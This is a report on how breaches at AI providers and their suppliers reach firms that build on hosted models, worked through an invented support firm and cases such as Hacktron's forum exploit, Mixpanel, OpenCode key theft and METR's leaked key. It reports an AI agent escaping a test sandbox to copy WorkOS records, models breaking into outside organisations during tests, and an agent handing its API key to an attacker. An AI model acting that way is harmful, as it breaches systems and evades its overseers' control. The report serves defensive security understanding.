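# How attacks on AI model providers reach the firms that build on their models, and what those firms can do

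## What does an application depend on when it is built on another company's model?

Many software products rely on an AI model that a different company trained and runs. A shop's support chat, a law firm's document search and a programmer's coding assistant may all send their text to the same supplier and act on the model's output. An attacker who breaks into that supplier can therefore harm firms that use the model without attacking them directly.

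Foundation models are large, general-purpose models on which people build many different products. Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, treat this adaptability as their defining feature. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that a foundation model is so expensive to make that it must serve many uses to earn the money back. It warns that if a whole field builds on one or a few models, a quirk in one of them could appear everywhere at once. The paper is about bias rather than attacks, but a deliberate fault would spread in the same way.

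In this report, a provider is a company that trains a foundation model, runs it for customers, or both. An application builder, or builder, is a firm whose product depends on a provider's model. The builder's software sends requests to the hosted model and receives answers through an interface called an API. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the builder to the provider. Anyone who has the key can use the builder's account and spend its money. Providers usually also publish an SDK, a code library that runs inside the builder's own systems and makes the API easier to call. Some builders send their requests through a gateway, which forwards them to one or more providers and often holds the API keys.

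### One refund, step by step

Larkdesk is an invented firm used as the example throughout. It has twelve employees and sells a customer-support assistant to online shops. The assistant reads tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds. Larkdesk rents the model behind it through an API and has never trained one itself.

A shopper writes that a kettle never arrived and asks for the money back. The message goes to the shop's ticketing system, which belongs to yet another company and which Larkdesk can log in to. Larkdesk's program, running on rented cloud servers, picks up the ticket and builds a prompt from its own standing instructions, the shopper's text and a list of tools. A tool is an operation the model can request by name. Larkdesk offers two, one to look up an order and one to pay a refund. This is an ordinary use of tools, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists "Issue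 refunds for a lost order" among its first examples.

The program then passes the prompt to the provider's SDK. Larkdesk did not write that code, but it runs with the same access as the rest of the program, so it could read the API key, the password to the order database and every ticket that passes through. Libraries also depend on other libraries. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced the code behind 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and AI programs. The applications listed 6,089 libraries (counting versions separately), which needed another 2,773. Programs on a sharing site differ from commercial products, so these figures are a better guide to how libraries depend on each other than to how many a firm like Larkdesk uses.

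If Larkdesk uses a gateway, the request goes there first, and the gateway's operator sees every prompt and answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, changing one setting is enough to send requests through a gateway.

At the provider, a request passes through several systems besides the model. A router picks a server, safety classifiers screen the text, and sampling logic chooses each next word from the model's probabilities. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats each safety filter as a separate component of the supply chain, one that is updated separately and could itself be compromised. An intruder who controlled a filter could let harmful content through for chosen customers while the monitoring showed nothing unusual. The provider and its suppliers may also keep copies of the text.

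The model's first answer is a request to look up the order. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that "the model never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured message that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, and Larkdesk's code runs the tool. The code fetches the order record and sends it to the model in a second request, along with the whole conversation so far. The model then returns a call to the refund tool. Larkdesk's code uses another secret key to pass the instruction to a payment company, which makes the refund. The code reports the outcome in a third request, and the model returns the sentence that the shopper reads.

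For one kettle, Larkdesk has sent the provider the shopper's words three times and the order record twice, and two of the model's three answers have caused code to run on Larkdesk's side. Larkdesk has some control over what the model's output determines. OpenAI advises builders to have their own code fill in any values it already has, such as the order number, so that the model's output determines whether to refund but not which order. Builders have less control over some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, which run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished by the time the builder sees the response.

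Larkdesk also depends on software outside the path of the request. Its engineers have the provider's desktop app and a coding assistant on the same laptops that hold the firm's source code and many of its passwords.

### Five routes for harm

Security specialists usually sort harm into loss of confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) or availability (continuity). *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences for systems built on language models, labels threats this way. The refund example shows five routes by which trouble at a provider could cause a firm those losses.

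| Route | What could happen at Larkdesk | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data held by the provider and its suppliers | An intruder reads tickets, names and order details without going near Larkdesk's systems | Secrecy |
| Keys and connected accounts | An intruder uses Larkdesk's API key, or a login that links an upstream service to Larkdesk's other accounts | Secrecy and continuity; correctness too, if the account allows changes |
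| Installed software | A tampered SDK, desktop app or coding assistant runs on Larkdesk's servers or laptops | All three |
| The model's own answers | The model returns false statements or wrong tool calls, such as a refund that nobody is owed | Correctness; secrecy too, if a tool can send data out |
| Availability | The provider goes offline, suspends accounts or withdraws a model | Continuity |

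Installed software gives attackers the most access, because code running inside the firm has the same permissions as the firm's own programs. The data a firm sends to its provider gives them less, but that data can also be exposed through software the provider gets from others. Moia and colleagues mention a fault in ChatGPT's open-source components that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. Data can also leak without a break-in. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the security guidance body OWASP, warns that unclear terms may let a model's operator train on an application's data, which the model can later expose.

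A stolen key threatens continuity. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that hard monthly spending limits arrived in July 2026. Once a customer reaches its limit, the API refuses its requests. The limit protects Larkdesk's money from a thief, but it also lets the thief shut off the assistant by using up the month's budget.

Builders have to plan for losing access to a model even without an attack. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before a generally available model is retired and at least three months for specialised variants, but preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. Several GPT-5 and o3 versions are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after the notice. For safety or compliance concerns, OpenAI promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. A provider that found signs of tampering in a model would presumably use such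 an exception, and Larkdesk would then have to move its product to another model at short notice.

### The pattern before AI

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the software version, in which an intruder enters a vendor's network and plants malicious code in a product before the vendor sends it to customers. Of the five routes, only installed software fits that description neatly, so the broader definition above suits hosted models better.

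The best-known case is SolarWinds, a Texas company whose program Orion helped customers manage their own networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's systems as early as January 2019. From February 2020 it planted malicious code in a file that went out with genuine Orion updates between late March and early June. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* places the tampering in the build pipeline, the automated system that assembles and releases software, and not in the stored source code. On a customer's machine the file lay dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information and sent it to the intruders, who chose where to go further. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update. SolarWinds estimated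 that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, and an official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. Some customers escaped by luck because they either never installed the download or ran it on servers without internet access, where the code could not contact the intruders. The intruders seem to have passed over the others because they were spies who wanted only targets with valuable intelligence.

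Spies of that kind would have had little interest in Larkdesk, but a thief who wants money or API keys has reason to exploit every victim within reach. The small fraction of victims exploited in the SolarWinds case should therefore not reassure a builder.

### How a hosted model differs from ordinary software

Once SolarWinds had named the affected versions of Orion, each customer could check the copy it had installed. A hosted model leaves nothing on Larkdesk's machines to examine, and even having a copy of the model would help less than one might expect. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" and says that inspecting them reveals little. What a model has learned is stored in an enormous number of numerical weights, not in code that a reviewer could read for problems. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that changes to a few weights might have little noticeable effect, but at some threshold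 they can alter behaviour dramatically.

A hosted model can also change while the builder's own software stays the same. The name "chat-latest" in OpenAI's API points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a newer version in August, October and November 2026. Builders can avoid this by requesting a fixed version, as OpenAI recommends for production use. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a given model name never change. The guarantee does not cover the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behaviour from a stable model that an update to these parts is the most likely cause.

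Three accidental faults at Anthropic showed how much those surrounding parts matter when they degraded Claude's answers for weeks in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces one of them to requests that went to servers meant for much longer texts. On 5 August, this fault affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Customers started complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual complaints, and Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The misrouting also affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, though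 far more rarely, so two builders using the same model could have had answers of quite different quality.

Larkdesk could have done little except notice the change. It had installed nothing new, so it had no update to reverse. OpenAI's customers were in the same position in September 2026, when OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in two of its GPT-6 models and advised customers to rerun their tests.

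The last difference is that a hosted model's answers can trigger actions in other systems. When a tool that drafts letters gets a bad answer, a person has the chance to delete the bad paragraph. In Larkdesk's product, the same fault can send money to the wrong person before any employee reads the answer. Larkdesk's own code issues the refund with Larkdesk's own payment key, so the provider is not involved in that step. To the payment company, a refund caused by a corrupted answer looks the same as any other.

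## How have attackers got into AI companies?

The publicly known break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly started in ordinary office technology such as email, a discussion forum and sales software, and none started with an attack on a model. A builder like Larkdesk needs to know how close each intruder came to customer data, to the software the provider releases and to the weights of its models, because harm could spread from any of these. The intruder's purpose also matters. Researchers who break in and report it prove that a way in existed, but their success is weak evidence that a criminal had found it. A failed attack is evidence that a real adversary was trying to get in but had no working route.

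### A support request with an attachment

In May 2024 a group that security researchers call SweetSpecter emailed a few OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. This was phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to get someone to open a file or give up a password. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the group had previously targeted political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and nobody had publicly linked it to an attack on an American AI company.

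The attachment, "some problems.zip", contained a Windows shortcut file. Shortcuts usually open a program or document, but they can also run commands. If an employee had opened this one, a Word document would have appeared with a list of error and service messages from ChatGPT. This was roughly what the email had promised, so the employee would have had little reason to worry. In the background, the shortcut would have unpacked and started SugarGh0st RAT, a remote access trojan, which is a program that lets someone far away operate the computer. It could run commands, take screenshots and copy data out. Proofpoint, which sells email security, adds in its *Security Brief* that the program could also record keystrokes.

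Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all with an apparent link to one leading American AI organisation. It did not name the organisation, but OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. The campaign was cheap because the attackers wrote from a free email account and used a customised version of an older trojan. They showed an interest in reaching "technical personnel", which helps explain the disguise, since support workers read strangers' messages and pass the hard ones to engineers. Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. It had found traces of Chinese in the group's earlier work, but it could not confidently connect the emails to any state's aims. China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking, as Fiegerman noted in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024).

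OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source, which it describes only as credible. The source said the emails were going to both the corporate and personal accounts of OpenAI's staff. The company's security team contacted the employees who seemed to be targets and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. OpenAI did not say whether anything blocked the emails to personal accounts, which a corporate mail filter does not normally protect. It describes the whole campaign as "failed attempts to compromise employee accounts", so it apparently concluded that nobody had run the file, though for the personal accounts that conclusion may rest on what employees remembered.

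If the trojan had run, its operator would have had much the same access as the computer's user. That could have included customers' tickets and account details on a support worker's computer, or source code and passwords for the build pipeline on an engineer's. The operator would have needed further steps to tamper with a release or copy a model's weights. A home computer might have held nothing of interest unless the employee also used it for work.

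The investigation also turned up ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the emails. Their operators had asked about known software flaws, requested variations on a job-recruitment message and looked for attachment names that would not get blocked. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the group could have got the same help from public sources. It made the attempt public in October 2024, five months after the tip.

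### A theft from OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. Its article, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), says the hacker copied the details from an online forum where employees discussed their newest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Times did not report how the hacker got in.

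OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and therefore not a threat to national security.

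The executives' test for telling the public is reasonable but incomplete, because it considers only what the thief took. Engineers' conversations can also reveal which internal systems exist and who has access to them, and a thief could use this in a second attack on something customers depend on. Nothing in the Times article suggests that this happened. OpenAI's belief that the hacker acted alone is harder to assess, because the company formed it without asking the agency best placed to check.

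Some employees were alarmed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on the safety of future AI, wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said he was fired for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. A spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure.

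Builders may not learn of a theft at a provider until it becomes public, which can take more than a year. Larkdesk could have signed up with OpenAI in May 2023, read everything the company had published about security, and still not known about a break-in that all of OpenAI's staff had heard about a month earlier.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's source code

On 25 July 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm, used an OpenAI employee's account to propose a change to OpenAI's internal code. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* identifies them as three researchers in India. They had found the first weakness less than 72 hours earlier, in the way a public forum handled pictures. Their own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), describes a chain of weaknesses that began in software OpenAI had not written.

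OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, an open-source discussion program. Discourse lets users upload images, and it used the open-source library libheif to decode some of them. Libheif's developers had fixed a serious flaw about a year earlier, but the copy that came with Discourse lacked the fix. The researchers gained control of the forum by uploading an image made to exploit the flaw.

A help forum holds few secrets, but this one was valuable because people could log in to it with their OpenAI account. With this arrangement, called single sign-on, one login service confirms a person's identity to several websites, so the person does not need a separate password for each. The sites have to rely on that confirmation, and the login service has to limit what each site can do with it. OpenAI had configured its service wrongly, so anyone who controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT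 account of a person who logged in there.

A ChatGPT account also gives access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users can connect both products to other services. The researchers took over several employees' accounts. They used one employee's Codex to reach GitHub, the service where OpenAI keeps much of its code, and opened a pull request, a proposed code change for others to review. They chose this to prove their access because it didn't require reading anything confidential.

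The last day went quickly:

- Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, the researchers gained control of the forum.
- Between 08:00 and 10:00, they reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws.
- Between 13:30 and 15:30, they entered employees' accounts, opened the pull request, added it to their report and stopped testing. They also contacted friends at OpenAI directly.
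- At 22:49, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the problem, roughly 14 hours after the first report.

Discourse had its own fix ready two days later and published a warning on 28 July. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 in September.

According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, the researchers built the first version of their attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. This version worked on their own copy of Discourse but failed against OpenAI's forum, which had an extra memory protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way around the protection. OpenAI's defence therefore became inadequate because a new model was released, even though nothing had changed at OpenAI.

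OpenAI had only partly authorised this research. Its bounty programme explicitly excluded tests against the Discourse forum, and the company said it was paying for the flaw on its own side, not for the actions against Discourse. The researchers also entered employees' accounts after they had reported the forum break-in, to demonstrate how serious the flaw was. By their account they took care not to learn anything sensitive, but a thief could have used the same route.

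Of all the cases here, this one offered the most direct route from a provider's mistake to a customer's systems. As rootxharsh and colleagues point out, the flaw exposed any user who logged in to the forum, not only OpenAI's staff. Suppose that a Larkdesk engineer had logged in to ask about an error message, and had linked ChatGPT to Larkdesk's GitHub, Slack and email. A criminal in control of the forum might then have read Larkdesk's source code and messages without using its API key.

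The risk to released software is harder to judge. A pull request changes nothing until someone accepts it, so a criminal would have had to get a malicious change past reviewers and automated checks, or find an account with more permissions. According to Deutscher, people told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI later told Reuters that the repository does not hold all of its code, critical details of its models or any model weights. The two descriptions are at least partly compatible, because code can reveal how a company trains its models without including the trained models themselves.

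### Into Anthropic through its business software

On 26 October 2026 The Washington Post reported that AI agents from Cathedral, a security startup, had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded the company. The agents found paths to sensitive information in less than 12 hours. But Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, as Yildirim reported in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026).

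The agents succeeded when they turned to commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Neither side has named the vendors or the flaws. According to Cathedral's draft report, which the Post reviewed, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that every company that buys software from vendors is exposed in the same way, whether or not it builds models.

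Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had got into a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The data in them included business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic records of user accounts. The company said that the researchers did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, source code or model weights. If Larkdesk had dealt with Anthropic's sales staff, Cathedral's agents might have been able to see the name and email address of Larkdesk's contact person, but not the tickets that Larkdesk sends to the model. A criminal could still use a contact list to write convincing emails in Anthropic's name.

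Anthropic's monitoring detected some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to a Chinese-language summary of the Post's article, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic also informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the vendor had confirmed a fix. Fast detection limits how much an intruder can copy, but it helps less against software agents that can get in within hours and start copying at once.

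Cathedral did this work under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems. Anthropic accuses it of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating the consequences for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' confidence. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation and told the paper that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said the risk from outside applications was hard for every company, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

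Attackers also went through suppliers when they tampered with the Axios and TanStack code libraries and when they stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used. In April 2026, outsiders gained unauthorised access through a contractor to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. They were not researchers testing Anthropic's defences at its invitation. One commentator told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess", meaning that outsiders could work out the web address. Fortune (2026) had earlier revealed that Mythos existed, after Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database. This kind of access to a hosted model only lets people send it requests, as a customer would. It does not give them a copy of the model's weights or the power to change the answers that other customers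 receive.

### People who already have access

An employee can attack a company without having to break in. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers. Prosecutors charged him with installing the device, which he had allegedly hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI dismissed him (SecurityWeek, *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

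The court filing also alleges that the engineer used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he wanted to know which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He is a Saudi national, and a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. According to Yildirim, the FBI is exploring whether he was trying to obtain information for the Saudi government. That remains a suspicion, and the charge concerns only the recorder.

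The alleged target was what executives said to each other. Neither the charge nor the reporting around it mentions customer data, released software or model weights. The search tool is more worrying for builders, because an internal assistant that can find any document for an honest employee can also find it for a dishonest one, or for an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

In March 2024, prosecutors also charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm, as Fiegerman mentions.

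Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had been warning about its security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to top executives and the board, and some concluded that the company cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that the controls were so loose that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the technology fairly easily. One complaint was that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was so large and confusing that it may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

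Reuters did not name its five sources, and former employees may have grievances. But the Hacktron break-in gives some support to their description, because the researchers needed only one employee's Codex account to reach the same repository. It does not support the wider charge that management ignored the problem.

OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. A spokesperson said that its recent measures "show that programme doing its job". The company also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed that it had restricted access to such work. In August 2026, the month after Hacktron's report, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure,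 according to another person familiar with the matter. A company does not usually reassign that many engineers unless it thinks it has a lot to fix, so the move fits both the critics' account of OpenAI's past security and the company's statement that it now invests heavily in defence.

### "No access" and "no evidence of access"

The table shows how close each case came to what builders depend on. Much of it is based on the companies' own statements.

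| Case | Kind | Customer data | Released software | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Theft | None stolen, according to two sources | Hacker did not enter the systems where OpenAI builds its AI | Hacker did not enter the systems that hold its AI |
| SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI, May 2024 | Failed attempt | None | None | None |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos, April 2026 | Misuse of a restricted model | None reported | None reported | None reported |
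| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Research, partly outside the bounty rules | Accounts of people who logged in to the forum were open to takeover | Researchers could propose changes to internal code | OpenAI says they are not in that repository |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Research under an official programme, with a dispute over the rules | Business contacts and basic account records, but no conversations, according to Anthropic | Anthropic says source code was out of reach | Anthropic says weights were out of reach |
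| Recording device at OpenAI, October 2026 | Criminal charge against an employee | None reported | None reported | None reported |

A company can support a claim that an intruder had "no access" to some data in two ways. It can show that the intruder had no way to reach the data, for instance because the data sits in a separate system that the stolen account cannot open. Or it can show that it has complete records of everyone who opened the data, and that the intruder is not in them.

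When a company reports "no evidence of access", it means the company looked for traces of an intruder and found none. How reassuring that is depends on what its records could show. A firm that kept no records could truthfully report no evidence. Many systems delete old entries after a few weeks or months, and an intruder with enough control may erase them. The entries that remain can also look like normal activity. Hacktron's researchers acted through a real employee's Codex account, so a record of their pull request might have looked like the employee's own work.

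Organisations do not always notice intrusions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and two of them said they had not detected it (Fortune, 2026). Until they learned of the intrusions, both could have truthfully told their customers that they had no evidence of a breach.

Anthropic said flatly that Cathedral's researchers had not reached conversations, source code or weights. On whether anyone else had exploited the same flaws, it said only that it had no "evidence", according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian summary of the Post's report. The first claim was easier to establish because Anthropic knew who Cathedral was and roughly when its agents had been active, so it could trace their activity. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of leaving things out of its report, so it could not rely on that report alone, and its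 denial must rest on its own records or on barriers between its systems. To rule out other intruders, it would have to search for people it knew nothing about, over the whole period in which the flaws existed, and some of the relevant records may belong to the software vendor.

OpenAI closed the path through its forum within a day of learning about it, but it is also unclear whether anyone had used it before then. To find out, the company would need login records from the whole time that the flaw existed, and it would have to tell a thief's logins apart from those of the account's owner.

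## What can an attacker do with customer data and keys stolen upstream?

An intruder can steal a lot of data about a provider's customers without gaining access to its models. Larkdesk's provider has to identify Larkdesk, bill it and process its requests, all of which creates records. The provider's own suppliers hold some of these records because they run its web statistics, sales software or customer support.

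| Record | What it could contain about Larkdesk | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Engineers' names and work emails, an account ID, their browser and operating system | Write convincing emails |
| Billing records | Address, invoices, account balance, usage | Send false invoices, or pick out big spenders |
| Sales and support messages | Notes of calls, support tickets, chat excerpts | Pose as a real contact with a real problem |
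| Prompts and answers | Shoppers' messages, names and orders | Sell personal data, or search it for passwords |
| Uploaded files and datasets | Old tickets for testing a model or fine-tuning it (training it further for a narrow task) | The same, with years of tickets in one file |
| Stored secrets | Keys that let the provider fetch Larkdesk's data | Log in to Larkdesk's other services |
| Connected accounts | Permission to read Larkdesk's code, files or email | Act there with Larkdesk's own rights |

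Since November 2025, intruders have taken every kind of record in this table from AI companies or from firms that supply them.

How much an intruder finds depends partly on how long the provider keeps customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, keeps no prompts or answers from its ordinary model service by default. That default covers only live requests. If Larkdesk uploads old tickets to train or test a model, the provider has to store them at least until the job finishes, and they may stay there for months if nobody deletes them. In October 2026 intruders took parts of some customers' datasets from Fireworks, which found no evidence that they had seen live prompts or answers.

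### The Mixpanel theft

OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to study how people used platform.openai.com, the website where builders manage their API accounts. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing ("smishing") campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its post *Our response to a recent security incident*. It has not explained how the messages led to a break-in. The messages probably tricked someone into giving up a login, since Mixpanel cancelled active logins and reset every employee's password.

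The attacker exported a dataset about OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what a record could contain:

- the name and email address on the account
- an approximate location (city, state and country)
- the operating system and browser
- the websites that had referred the person to OpenAI's site
- organisation or user IDs

The dataset did not include chats, API requests, usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs.

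OpenAI says Mixpanel discovered the breach on 9 November, a day later than Mixpanel says it did. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share a copy of the stolen dataset until 25 November. OpenAI announced the theft the next day and began writing to the people affected. The thief had the data for more than two weeks before OpenAI could see who was in it.

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, then stopped using the company and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* quotes OpenAI's initial statement that the theft had not affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI had to correct this on 19 December, when it added that the dataset covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent tickets to its help centre or logged in to the API site. It said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

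### How a contact list becomes a second phish

None of these fields would let anyone log in to anything. But OpenAI warned customers that an attacker could use them for phishing.

Suppose Larkdesk's lead engineer was on the list. The thief would know her name, work email and city, Larkdesk's organisation ID and the fact that she uses a Mac. She might then get an email about the Mixpanel incident that seems to come from OpenAI's security team. It would quote the correct organisation ID, say the theft affected Larkdesk and offer a copy of the stolen records as an attachment. She knows OpenAI is writing to customers about the incident, so she is expecting a message like this. If she opens the attachment, malware could reach the source code and passwords on her laptop.

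Knowing a target's operating system helps the attacker choose the attachment. The SweetSpecter emails to OpenAI's staff carried a Windows shortcut, which would have been useless against a Mac. An attacker with Mixpanel's list could send each person a file that works on their computer.

A careful reader might still recognize the email as fake. OpenAI says it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat, and it told customers that they did not need to replace their keys after this incident. An email urging Larkdesk to submit its key for replacement would contradict both statements. But the engineer would have to know about these statements, and an attacker who sends a malicious attachment doesn't need to ask for a secret.

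Records of past conversations would make a fake message even more convincing. In October 2026 an intruder copied such records from WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера* (Antipov, 2026). The stolen records contained names, phone numbers, job titles, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) advises customers to verify unexpected requests even when a message mentions a real colleague or support conversation.

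The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from an isolated test environment while a security researcher was testing its hacking ability, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The agent found an internal sales tool that WorkOS had mistakenly left open to the internet, and got in with a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. It first entered on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the agent had copied records in bulk. An independent forensics firm confirmed the researcher's role from WorkOS's logs, but WorkOS has to rely on the researcher's word that the data was deleted.

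Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, groups the WorkOS breach with breaches at Northflank and Trigger.dev, which run developers' software in the cloud. "AI-linked" can mean that hackers stole access to AI models or used AI tools to attack faster. The WorkOS breach was AI-linked only because an AI agent carried it out. It did not begin with AI credentials, and WorkOS does not list any among the stolen data. Stolen credentials would be a greater worry at hosting companies such as Northflank and Trigger.dev, because customers' programs need keys to reach other services and the host often stores those keys.

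### What a stolen key permits

A thief can use a stolen API key until someone revokes it. The key does not by itself let the thief read shoppers' messages as they arrive, because each request returns only its own answer. But if the provider also stores Larkdesk's files or fine-tuned models, a key with broad permissions may give the thief access to them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts its keys by how much harm a thief could do with them. It treats keys to unreleased models, or to models without their usual safeguards, as much more sensitive than keys to public models (METR, 2026).

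A thief who wants many keys can target a company that stores them for its customers. Gateways do this, which is one reason malware in the gateway software LiteLLM was so dangerous. Some AI coding tools do it too. OpenCode, a popular one, has an optional hosted service called Console, where a team can save its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key. Console uses the key to send the team's requests, so the members never see it. This is safer than sharing the key in a chat, but one breach of the company could expose many teams' keys.

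On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was already shutting down, according to Poireault (2026) in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. The next morning, OpenCode emailed 1.4% of Console users to warn them that their saved keys might have leaked. It has not said how many people that is. Its chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure includes people who never used Console.

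The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) collects several users' claims of losses. One reported $281 of unauthorised use on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key, and another reported losing $1,700. A third reported about €200 of Google usage and a suspended project, and so apparently lost service as well as money. OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. Deleting a key from Console would not have helped these users, because a thief's copy would still work until the provider revoked it. A spending limit in Console would not have helped either, because Console counts only the requests that pass through it, and a thief can send requests directly to the provider.

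### Three weeks on METR's account

In March 2026, METR lost a key to its account for public models. One of its researchers had set up a small program on a personal cloud server that ran AI agents and held the key. The researcher had put the program on the web behind a Google login. But it was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written most of it from loose instructions. A fault in the code silently switched off the login check, and anyone could use the program for several days.

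METR suspects that the attacker found the program by searching public lists of new websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR did not have to pay because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

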